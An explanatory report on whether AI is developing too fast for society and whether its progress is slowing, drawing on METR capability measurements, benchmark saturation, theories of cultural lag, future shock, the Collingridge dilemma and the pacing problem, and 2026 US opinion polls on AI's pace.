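# Is AI moving too fast for society, and is its progress slowing?

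## What "too fast", "slowing" and "plateau" mean

Many people think that artificial intelligence (AI) is developing faster than society can cope with. Some researchers and commentators think that its progress is slowing, because its methods yield less and less improvement for the money spent. In both claims, "AI" mostly means the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These computer programs write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves.

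*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), written for the polling centre AP-NORC, reported that 64% of American adults held this view in a national poll in late September 2026. Six weeks later the AI100 panel, a group of experts who assess the field every five years for Stanford University, wrote that the main recipe of the past five years was running into limits of data and computing power. The last of the panel's twelve main findings, listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026), seems to conflict with that remark. It was that the pace of AI development has been unprecedented and, if it holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

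The two views can both be right. The panel was judging how much further one method of improving AI can go, whereas "too fast" compares the pace of AI with the pace of whatever has to keep up with it. Progress can slow down and still be too fast for society to keep up.

### Capability, uptake and absorption

The pace of AI can refer to its capability, uptake or absorption. Capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests it, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Uptake is how many people and organisations use AI, how often and for what. Absorption is how people, firms, professions and laws adjust to AI, which includes people coming to understand the technology.

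Any of these can change while the others stay the same. OSWorld is a test in which AI agents (models that act on a computer instead of only answering) do ordinary computer tasks. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, accuracy on OSWorld rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% in 2025. That gain changed nothing in an office where nobody had installed such an agent.

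Uptake can grow without a new model, for example when a student gets a classmate to start using last year's chatbot. Stanford HAI put adoption of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, at nearly 53%, and found that it had reached mass use faster than the personal computer or the internet.

Absorption increases when, for example, a school sets rules for which homework pupils may do with a chatbot, even if the pupils and the chatbot stay the same. The news site Stark Insider (2026) reported from the same index that only half of US middle and high schools had an AI policy of any kind by spring 2026. The index's co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, described a field "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt".

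The most careful form of the complaint that AI is moving too fast is that capability and uptake are outrunning absorption. This complaint does not depend on capability continuing to grow. If every AI company stopped work tomorrow, half the schools would still need to write an AI policy. A gap can also do harm without wide uptake. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) notes from the panel's findings that AI systems have found serious security flaws in software. A single attacker with such a system could catch a slow-moving organisation unprepared.

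### Slowdown, plateau, acceleration and diminishing returns

Progress accelerates when capability improves by more per year than before, and slows when capability still improves but by less. In a plateau, improvement shrinks towards nothing as capability nears a ceiling.

People often confuse diminishing returns with a slowdown. Returns diminish when each further unit of input (money, computing power or data) buys less improvement than the last, whereas progress slows when models improve less per year. A company with diminishing returns can keep improving its models at the same yearly rate, or a higher one, if it adds chips quickly enough. Progress will also slow at a company whose returns have not fallen if investors stop funding its chips.

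So AI progress can stay steady despite diminishing returns, as long as spending rises fast enough. In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) asked whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and doubted that benchmark curves could settle it. A graph of scores against dates doesn't show what each score cost. Developers can't multiply their spending for ever, so diminishing returns are a reason to expect a slowdown later, unless developers find a cheaper way to make progress first.

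One example of acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which assessed research at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. METR estimated that capability there was improving about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check little of the basis for the estimate.

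Saying that AI is improving "by less per year" also requires a unit of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argued that nobody can say whether AI is "hitting the wall" or improving exponentially without a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same difference in temperature. Lewis holds that no such scale exists for AI. A test score can show which of two models is better without showing how much better.

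This is a good reason to distrust any claim about "AI progress" that doesn't name a scale. It is a weaker reason to give up measuring, because some scales use units that have meaning outside the test. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If the time horizon doubles at regular intervals, it gains more hours each year than the year before, which sounds like acceleration, but its percentage growth stays the same. METR tracks the doublings, so a slowdown on its measure means that each doubling takes longer than the one before.

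### How developers make a model

The core of a model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set those numbers in stages.

The first stage, and usually the largest, is pre-training. Developers run huge amounts of text and other data through the network, which predicts each next piece from what came before. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's numbers to make the correct continuation more probable. Over a vast number of adjustments, the network picks up grammar, facts, some programming and much else, because all of it helps with prediction. Developers track the result with the pre-training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts data it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

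Every adjustment takes arithmetic, which is done by specialised chips in data centres. More computing power, which people in the field call "compute", lets developers train a bigger network on more data. "Scaling" is the practice of building models with ever more computing power and data, and the AI100 panel saw this practice approaching its limits.

Reinforcement learning follows pre-training. The model attempts tasks, something checks the results, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to good ones. The check can be as simple as comparing a mathematics answer with the known solution or running code against its tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a simplified version for its January 2025 model, R1. According to Stanford HAI, this version compares groups of the model's outputs against preset rules, so DeepSeek needed neither labelled data nor a second model to act as critic.

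Such training suits verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) points out that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes long to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. Progress is therefore likely to be uneven. AI can improve a lot at coding and only a little at judgement in the same year, so people who look at different tasks will form different views of the pace.

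Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released the first one in September 2024. These models use extra computing power to answer each question, on top of what their training took. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measured how much models can do without writing out those steps. The length of task that models could manage doubled roughly every year, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could manage tasks that take a person about three minutes. METR, which lets models write out their steps and use tools, has found that the length doubles every few months and has reached many hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the recent gain depends on the work models do before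 they answer.

The autumn's two claims can also both be true when they concern capability alone. A developer who runs short of fresh text for pre-training can put computing power into reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, so one source of improvement may be running out while overall capability still rises.

### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare AI models. Most have a top score, which limits their use as a record of progress. Once the best models get nearly everything right, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated. Stanford HAI found that tests meant to stay hard for years were saturating within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions its makers designed to be hard for AI and to favour human experts, frontier models (the most capable of their time) gained 30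 percentage points in one year.

Scores on a saturated benchmark flatten because the test can't measure further improvement, which on a graph is easy to mistake for a plateau. A child who gets full marks on the same arithmetic test every year may have moved on to calculus, but the marks wouldn't show it. Faulty questions add to the problem because they can keep even a perfect model from a perfect score, and a review cited by Stanford HAI found invalid questions in all nine benchmarks it covered. Contamination, where test questions get into the training data, has the opposite effect and raises scores without any gain in ability.

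Measuring in hours of human work does not remove the problem. In early 2026, METR's test put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks. The estimates were still rising steeply at that point, but they were no longer precise.

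### AI in December 2026

METR has since added longer and harder tasks. In the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. On METR's original tasks, the length of task that frontier models could complete had doubled every four months, and the update found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America. The AI100 panel says AI is already transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries.

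Models are weaker at work that requires judgement. METR also had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reported. But models are improving at this too. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, where a year earlier models had been "clearly below the bar". The AI100 panel found no economic effects in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concluded that AI "is not yet paying its way", as Constantin reported. AI's capability and uptake have both grown a lot in a few years, but the economy as a whole has so far changed much less.

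### What each kind of evidence can answer

Opinion surveys record how people feel about the pace of AI, which matters in a democracy whatever the pace is. They cannot measure that pace, and a respondent who says "too fast" may mean capability, uptake or poor regulation. Records of use are better for measuring uptake, but they count users and sessions, and a worker who has rebuilt a job around AI and one who occasionally pastes in an email can both be counted as users. Much of the evidence on absorption consists of reports from particular schools, professions or agencies under strain. These reports prove that strain exists and often show how it arises, but not how common it is. Theories of social lag can explain why institutions fall behind, but they do not measure how far behind institutions are now.

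Studies of scaling measure how results change with inputs, so they provide direct evidence about diminishing returns. Predicting a slowdown from them also requires an assumption about how fast the inputs will grow.

Capability tests are the most direct evidence on whether progress is slowing, and they measure trends more reliably than levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves, such as the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off.

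Fitting curves to such data is a less reliable way to predict a plateau, because growth that will later level off looks exponential at first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that small differences in early data can then lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

According to the same page, the test tasks are far from most jobs. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work draws on background knowledge and on other people. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those OpenAI had measured on its own work and 41 times those Google had measured on its own. The company data are closer to real work than any benchmark, but they come from a few companies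 that choose what to publish and whose staff are among the least typical users of AI.

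## Theories of why society falls behind new technology

The worry that technology outruns society is much older than AI. Four accounts of it, published between 1922 and 2011, still influence the debate. They differ over what falls behind: customs and institutions, individual people, the ability to change course, or the law.

### Cultural lag

The earliest of the four theories is William Ogburn's, in *Social Change* (1922). Ogburn, a sociologist at Columbia University, separated material culture (houses, machines, factories, raw materials) from "adaptive culture", the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to those things. He hypothesized that people take up a new machine because it brings them comfort, speed or wealth, without asking whether the law suits it. The old rules stay in place but fit the new conditions less well than they fitted the old ones, and Ogburn called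 the delay before somebody changes the rules "cultural lag".

Ogburn's opening example was the American forests. Early settlers had more trees than they wanted, so they cut and burned them to make farmland. The population and its industries then grew until wood was no longer plentiful, but the cutting went on as before. The country began conserving its forests in the early 1900s. Ogburn thought it should have begun a few decades earlier, and put the lag at a quarter of a century or more.

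He tested the idea more carefully on industrial accidents. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and the law of negligence, under which an injured worker sued whoever was at fault, worked tolerably well. Factories and railways made accidents common. Meanwhile the courts developed defences that let employers avoid paying if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, or if the worker or a colleague had been careless. New York's labour department investigated 902 accidents and found that 44% of the injured had received nothing, not even their medical expenses. From about 1910, states began to pass workmen's compensation laws, which made payment almost automatic, and by January 1922, 42 of the 48 states had one in force.

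Ogburn judged that the country had needed such laws since some time between 1850 and 1870, so he put the lag at about half a century. He estimated that industrial accidents killed 300,000 men between 1870 and 1910. The figure is rough because he had to apply 1913 accident rates to years with no records.

Germany had a workers' compensation scheme in 1884, so ignorance of the remedy can't explain why the United States took decades longer to adopt one. Ogburn partly blamed state legislatures, most of which met only every two years. He also pointed out that workers suffered the injuries, but representatives of the whole population had to vote for the change, and wealthier people often resisted reforms that they would have to pay for. Some customs, he argued, also survive because they still work elsewhere. Using up resources remained good business in general, which made the practice harder to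 give up in forestry.

Evidence that institutions regularly adjust before a technology arrives, or along with it, would count against the theory. Ogburn accepted that this could happen with a great deal of planning, and the encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag* records his later example of early Buddhist India, where religion drove change in the rest of the culture. Evidence that new rules leave people no better off would also count against the theory. Ogburn had some evidence that rules helped, since the accident rate in a group of iron and steel plants fell by about half in the five years after 1912, though he didn't credit compensation laws alone.

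Applied to AI, cultural lag describes society's delay in adapting to the technology, as with the schools that have no AI policy. Such a lag can continue even after AI capabilities start improving more slowly. The law of negligence, for example, would have kept failing people injured by factory machines even if the machines had not become more dangerous each year. A slowdown would mainly reduce the number of new lags. Ogburn expected lags to accumulate as material change accelerated, perhaps until a revolution cleared many of them at once.

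### Future shock

The journalist Alvin Toffler focused on how change affects individuals rather than institutions. Kirkus Reviews, in its 1970 review of his book *Future Shock*, traced the title term to an article he wrote in 1965 and defined it as the stress and disorientation people suffer from too much change in too short a time. In the book, Toffler forecast that "millions of ordinary, psychologically normal people" would suffer future shock before the end of the century.

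People fall behind because they are overloaded. Their work, shopping, leisure, housing, friendships and family life all change at once, and each change requires attention and decisions. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Future Shock*, a person's ability to adapt and make decisions breaks down once change passes a certain rate.

Toffler built on Ogburn, but their theories imply conflicting remedies. A school that hurries to catch up with AI, with new homework rules and exams every year, shortens the lag but also gives teachers and pupils more change to cope with.

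The theory of future shock is hard to refute unless someone says in advance how much change is too much. It would be weakened if the people whose lives changed most were no more distressed than anyone else. General impressions don't settle the matter, because they conflict. Colvin (2017), in *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now*, thought that future shock had arguably become the predominant force in society. Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, argued that the opposite had happened, and that the upheavals of the 1960s had come from people, not machines.

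Gioia also mentions one of Toffler's signs of overload, 15,000 academic journals with perhaps a million significant papers a year. Nobody can keep up with that many papers, and hardly anybody needs to. The amount of change in the world, including change from AI, is a poor guide to how much of it reaches any one person. Someone who follows the AI industry may feel overwhelmed by new models, while a neighbour who uses a chatbot for recipes doesn't notice them. The theory fits only one part of the worry about AI, the feeling of being overwhelmed, and only where AI has changed a person's daily life or looks certain to.

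### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), asked why people so rarely manage to steer a technology away from harm. He wrote that by the time people know enough to act, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, illustrates this with Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and lawmakers could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee what cars would do to the air or to social life. Today the harms are obvious, but change is difficult.

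*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee because the technology is still changing, and its effects appear only as people use it widely and build it into their economic and social life. Once the technology is established, it is hard to change because many other technologies have grown up around it and would have to change too.

Collingridge thought that forecasting would never solve this, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that he wanted societies to keep several technical options open. They note that a system of many small units leaves more room to change course than one with a few very large ones.

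Croy objected that flexibility costs money, and that someone who can't predict the harm can't tell how much to spend on it. He also pointed out that the effects of some new technologies are easier to predict than others. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the car.

Lead in petrol fits Collingridge's dilemma poorly. Croy's account lists it among the harms that nobody could have anticipated in 1908. Yet the European Environment Agency traces the first warning that lead damages the nerves to Dioscorides, a physician of the first century AD. Nobody in 1908 could have known that refiners would later add lead to petrol, but the refiners who did so could have known that it was poisonous, so ignorance does not explain their decision. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) finds that the dilemma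 rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and questions all of them. In the case of lead, the assumption about knowledge looks the weakest.

Collingridge's dilemma gives a reason to watch how quickly AI is adopted. If firms rebuild their work around today's models before anyone knows the effects on jobs or security, AI will become hard to control even if its capabilities never improve again. A slowdown in progress would make the effects easier to learn, because the models would change less while people studied them. It would help with control only if adoption slowed too. Evidence against Collingridge would include cheap and quick reversals of well-established technologies, or a record of early forecasts that proved right and led to effective controls.

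### The pacing problem

Lawyers have a narrower version of the complaint. In the chapter *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (Marchant, 2011), the legal scholar Gary Marchant argued that technology is accelerating while the institutions that make law are, if anything, slowing down. He gave a separate reason for each of them:

- Legislatures can deal with only a few of the issues before them, and often act only after a crisis. Once they have passed a law, they may not return to it for decades, even when everyone agrees that it is out of date, because they can't agree on a replacement.
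- Regulatory agencies have to support each new rule with more and more analysis, partly so that it will survive a challenge in court. Legal scholars call the result "ossification".
- Courts follow precedent, and single cases take years. In the Microsoft antitrust case, the appeal judges noted that they were ruling on conduct from six years earlier, which "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

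Many laws are also written as if circumstances won't change. In 1990 the US Congress set penalties for states with too much ozone in their air, based on the ozone standard at the time. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the penalties no longer made sense, and years of litigation and rewriting followed. Another law, the Delaney Clause of 1958, banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that about half of all chemicals could do so at very high doses, but Congress didn't update the clause until 1996.

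These cases show that law can be very slow, but Marchant has less support for the claim that the gap between law and technology is growing. As evidence of technological growth, he uses counts such as the number of DNA sequences in a public database, which rose from 606 in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. More sequences don't require a matching increase in laws, however. He also concedes that scholars dispute how slow and rigid rule-making has become, and much of his remaining evidence consists of experts in various fields saying that the law is behind.

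Regulating a technology late is not always a mistake. Marchant thought in 2011 that it was too early to regulate nanotechnology, because nobody yet knew its risks or even how to define it. American juries had to rule on the safety of silicone breast implants before researchers had gathered adequate data. Legislatures still face Collingridge's dilemma, because waiting for good evidence also gives the technology time to become entrenched.

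The pacing problem refers to the fear that AI laws will be obsolete by the time they take effect. There would be much less reason for this fear if old, general laws handled new cases well. A law against fraud, for instance, does not have to mention chatbots to cover a fraudster who uses one.

### Do people choose the speed?

Theories of lag can suggest that technology arrives from outside society and leaves people to adapt, a view scholars call technological determinism. LibreTexts' *Ogburn's Theory* distinguishes a hard version, in which technology governs how society is organised, from a soft one, in which technology drives progress but people may still decide some of the outcomes. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticises nearly every influential American who speaks about AI, including computer scientists, for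 treating it as basically out of control, whereas academic specialists see society as shaping technology.

People's choices affect how fast AI develops and changes society. Companies decide how much to spend on AI and when to release a model. If organisations set the pace of its effects, as some researchers hold, employers have a choice too. Marchant named two ways to close the gap between technology and law: slowing the technology or speeding up the law. Judging from history, he thought the first was very unlikely for technologies with economic or military value. That is a judgement about politics, which can turn out differently. Canada banned margarine, which had no military value, for most of the years between 1886 and 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it.

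But a lag can arise without an outside force whenever the people who set the speed are different from the people who have to adjust, as factory owners and injured workers were. A head teacher has no say in when OpenAI releases a model, so the school has to adjust to a pace it doesn't control. The objection therefore doesn't remove the gap, but it changes who is answerable for it and makes slowing down a possible remedy again.

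### What would "caught up" mean?

Ogburn saw this difficulty himself. He wrote that adjustment is a matter of degree, and asked "who shall say that these adjustments are ideal?" An existing rule seems to lag behind as soon as somebody thinks of a better one.

The answer changes the length of the lag in his own example. He started the clock between 1850 and 1870, before any country in his survey had a workmen's compensation law. If the count runs instead from the German scheme of 1884 to 1915, when most industrial states had acted, the American lag shrinks from about fifty years to about thirty. Both figures are defensible, since workers went without a remedy for about fifty years, and for the last thirty of those the United States had a foreign remedy it could have copied.

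Comparing places that have changed their rules with places that haven't can show a lag, even if nobody knows what the ideal rules are. For example, a school without an AI policy is behind only if schools with one do better. Showing a lag is harder for AI than it was for Ogburn, who wrote after the laws had passed and knew the outcome, because nobody yet knows which AI rules will last.

### Earlier alarms

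People have feared new technology before, and society has usually absorbed it. The foreword to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes the Luddites, skilled English weavers who smashed 1,100 textile machines in about three months from November 1811. The Luddites, whose name now means people who hate technology, said in their pamphlets that they opposed only "machinery hurtful to commonality", meaning machines that harmed the community and that it could not control.

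Textile machines spread anyway and industrial society survived, which is good evidence against predictions of collapse but weaker evidence that the alarm was foolish. The weavers were right to fear for their trade and their living standards, and the workers Ogburn counted died while the law was still adapting. People who say that society absorbed a technology are usually speaking decades later, about those who survived the transition.

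Some reply that this time the change is faster. Toffler thought the same of his own day, calling its upheaval "bigger, deeper, and more important" than the first industrial revolution. Rapid growth in capability isn't enough to show that AI is different, because speed matters when it makes rules fail soon after people make them. At the four-month doubling time that METR found, a school that reviews its AI policy once a year faces three doublings between reviews, but a rule that pupils must write their essays without AI may need no change.

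### What the theories predict about AI

Surveys can test whether future shock explains distress about AI. If overload causes the distress, people whose work and home life AI has changed most should report more strain than people it has barely affected. If people who never use AI are the most worried, distrust or fear of the future is a better explanation. Pollsters need to ask about respondents' own lives as well as about society. They may still miss some strain, because people who cope well with change probably take up AI first.

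Records of AI use are relevant to Collingridge's dilemma if they show how hard it would be to stop using AI. A person can give up a chatbot tomorrow, but a firm cannot stop that quickly if it no longer employs anyone able to do the work without AI. If firms switch easily between suppliers, or drop AI when the results disappoint them, control is less difficult than Collingridge feared.

Case reports can test cultural lag and the pacing problem, because fields differ in who has to agree to a change. The owner of a small firm can rewrite a procedure in a week, while a new statute needs the consent of many people, some of whom will lose by it. Both theories therefore predict longer delays in legislatures and courts than in firms. If firms struggle for just as long, the cause may be the time people need to learn what AI is good for. If a field that AI strained a few years ago has since recovered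 while the models kept improving, society may be adapting to AI as it did to earlier technologies. If the field is still writing rules for the last problem when the next one arrives, the lags Ogburn described are accumulating.

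## What opinion surveys show about the pace of AI

Four American pollsters ran six polls in 2026 asking whether AI is moving too fast, and in each one most respondents said it is. The share ranged from 59% to 71%. Much of that variation probably comes from how the pollsters worded the question rather than from changes in opinion.

In a poll of 1,005 registered voters for Fox News (2026) in late January, 59% said the use of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, according to *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026). A month later, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, asked 5,119 adults how fast AI was advancing, and 63% said "too quickly" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

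The polling company YouGov, which runs a regular survey with *The Economist*, asked three times. The figure was 71% in early May (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), 65% at the end of May (The Economist/YouGov, 2026) and 63% in late July (YouGov, 2026). The AP-NORC poll that opened this report was the last, surveying 2,140 adults in September.

| Poll (2026) | Respondents | What the question was about | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
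|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, random sample | Use of AI in the US | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% or less |
| Pew (Gottfried and colleagues), 17–23 February | 5,119 adults, random-sample panel | AI advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens, opt-in panel | Pace at which AI is advancing | 71% | 27% | 2% | Not an option |
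| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens, opt-in panel | AI advancing | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 1,559 adult citizens, opt-in panel | AI advancing | 63% | 24% | 2% | About 11% |
| AP-NORC (Labow), 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, random-sample panel | AI technology in the US developing | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% or less |

### How the question changes the answer

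The two YouGov polls in May are the easiest to compare, because the company drew both samples from the same panel within three weeks. In early May respondents had to choose one of three speeds. At the end of the month they could also answer "don't know", and 12% did. The share for "too fast" fell by six points and the share for the right pace by five. About half of the people who are unsure therefore seem to pick "too fast" when they can't answer "don't know". This estimate is rough, because the wording also changed slightly and each poll has a margin of error of about three and a half points.

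In Pew's survey, 63% of people chose "too quickly", but Pew also let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. If half of those unsure had chosen "too quickly", Pew's figure would have been about 71%, the same as YouGov's in early May. AP-NORC's 64% is effectively lower than Pew's 63%, because nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds.

In the AP-NORC and Fox News polls, 8% and 6% of respondents respectively thought AI was moving too slowly, compared with 1% or 2% in the other polls. This may be because both polls asked about AI in the United States, which could make some people think of a race against China. This explanation is a guess, because the polls also differ in other ways.

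Fox News also asked about the use of AI, which is closer to how widely AI is adopted than to what it can do. A voter could be unconcerned about what researchers are building and still dislike how many customer service lines use chatbots. Fox News has the lowest figure in the table, but the word "use" may not be the reason, because it surveyed registered voters and asked earlier than the other pollsters.

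Surveys find much more support for slowing AI down when they ask what people want than when they ask whether the present pace is too fast. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that 49% answered "too fast" in the 2023 AIMS survey by the Sentience Institute, which Pauketat, Ladak and Manoli (2024) describe as the first nationally representative survey on sentient AI. In a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI development down and 8% to speed it up, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. Someone who thinks the present pace is fine, or has no view of it, may still prefer slower to faster if those are the choices. In May 2025, an Axios Harris poll found that 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time", as AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reported. Few people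 are likely to reject that option, because it pairs going slowly with getting AI right.

The type of sample seems to matter less. When Pew and YouGov used similar wording and let people say they were unsure, their results were within two points of each other, even though they recruit people differently. Pew and AP-NORC invite randomly chosen people to join their panels. YouGov's panel consists of volunteers, and the company selects and weights a group of them to resemble the population. People who sign up to answer questions online might be more at ease with technology than everyone else.

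### Has the worry grown since 2023?

The AIMS result is the closest we have to a baseline for the question about pace. In that survey, 49% chose "too fast", 30% called the pace fine, 2% called it too slow and 19% weren't sure. In February 2026, Pew found about as many unsure respondents, but the share choosing "too quickly" was 14 points higher. Two pollsters with different wording can easily differ by several points, but 14 is more than double the gap between YouGov's polls in May, so more Americans probably find AI too fast now than in 2023. There is no sign of a rise within 2026, as YouGov's figure went from 65% in late May to 63% in late July, well within the margin of error.

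Pew Research Center has a longer series of surveys that ask the same basic question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share answering "more concerned" rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. Almost all of the increase came within a few months. The share was 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 52% at the start of August 2023 (Pew Research Center, 2026). It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

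AI capability grew greatly over those last three years, but public concern did not grow with it. People seem to have formed an opinion when chatbots arrived and kept it as the models improved. Polls are therefore a poor measure of how fast AI is advancing, and public opinion might not respond to a slowdown either.

The steady average also hides opposite shifts in two age groups, which cancel out. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% to 55%, while the share among people aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%.

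Other pollsters have found less stable attitudes. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey for Bentley University, found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 55% of respondents in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier. Both series suggest that opinion of AI worsened between 2025 and 2026. Gallup's figures do not show a steady decline since 2023, however, because the share who saw more harm than good fell before returning to near its 2023 level.

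### Democrats and Republicans

More Democrats than Republicans say AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's early May poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said so, a gap of 9 points (YouGov, 2026). The gap was 5 points in YouGov's late May poll (71% against 66%) and 12 points by late July. In September, AP-NORC found a gap of 22 points (76% against 54%).

In every one of these polls, a majority of both parties thought AI was moving too fast. Republicans and Democrats do differ, but the polls don't establish that they moved apart during 2026, even though the numbers in that order look like a split widening before the midterm elections. Only the late May and July polls are directly comparable, and the gap changed by 7 points between them. Each had roughly 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, so chance alone could change the gap by about 11 points in either direction, on a rough calculation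 from YouGov's margins of error. AP-NORC found a larger gap, but it used a different panel and asked about AI in the United States, which may well divide the parties more than a question about AI in general.

Republicans now have more confidence than Democrats that the government can regulate AI effectively, a reversal since 2024. Gottfried and colleagues found that 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no such confidence in 2024. By February 2026, the figure had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in between, which explains the reversal better than anything that happened in AI. Fox News (2025) found the same pattern in June 2025, when 52% of Republicans and 30% of Democrats thought the government could regulate AI properly.

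The swap hardly shows in the national totals. Fox News found 39% of voters confident in federal regulation of AI in 2023 and 36% in January 2026, and described the view as largely consistent. Draeger reads the fall as growing doubt, but each poll had a margin of error of three points, so the difference could be sampling error.

Some people who answer "too fast" may mean "too fast for this government to handle". If so, the gap between Democrats and Republicans on this question should shrink or reverse when the presidency next changes party. If it doesn't, the gap has more to do with how each party's supporters see the technology itself.

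### What people are afraid of

None of these pollsters followed its main question about pace by asking why, so the reasons have to come from other questions, where the most common fear is job losses. Pew found in June 2026 that 71% of adults expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup found that 79% expected fewer jobs over the next ten years. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that 64% feared job losses, the most common fear in every state, and 56% feared cognitive dependency, or relying too heavily on AI to think, which ranked second. Anthropic sells AI, so it had no obvious interest in inflating either number.

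People are less worried about their own jobs than about other people's. Quinnipiac found that 70% expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. YouGov got a higher figure in May, with 51% very or somewhat worried, by asking about jobs "that you and your family depend upon". That figure may include parents who feel secure in their own jobs but worry about a son's or daughter's.

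Loss of human control has become a mainstream concern too. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, raises both concerns, describing self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night and mentioning the killer robots of *The Terminator*. But when YouGov asked in late May whether everyone on earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed.

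Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) put that figure at 65%, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. AP-NORC found that 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. This public concern resembles the pacing problem, but lawyers such as Marchant blame the slowness of institutions in general, whereas the swap between the parties suggests that many voters blame whoever is in office.

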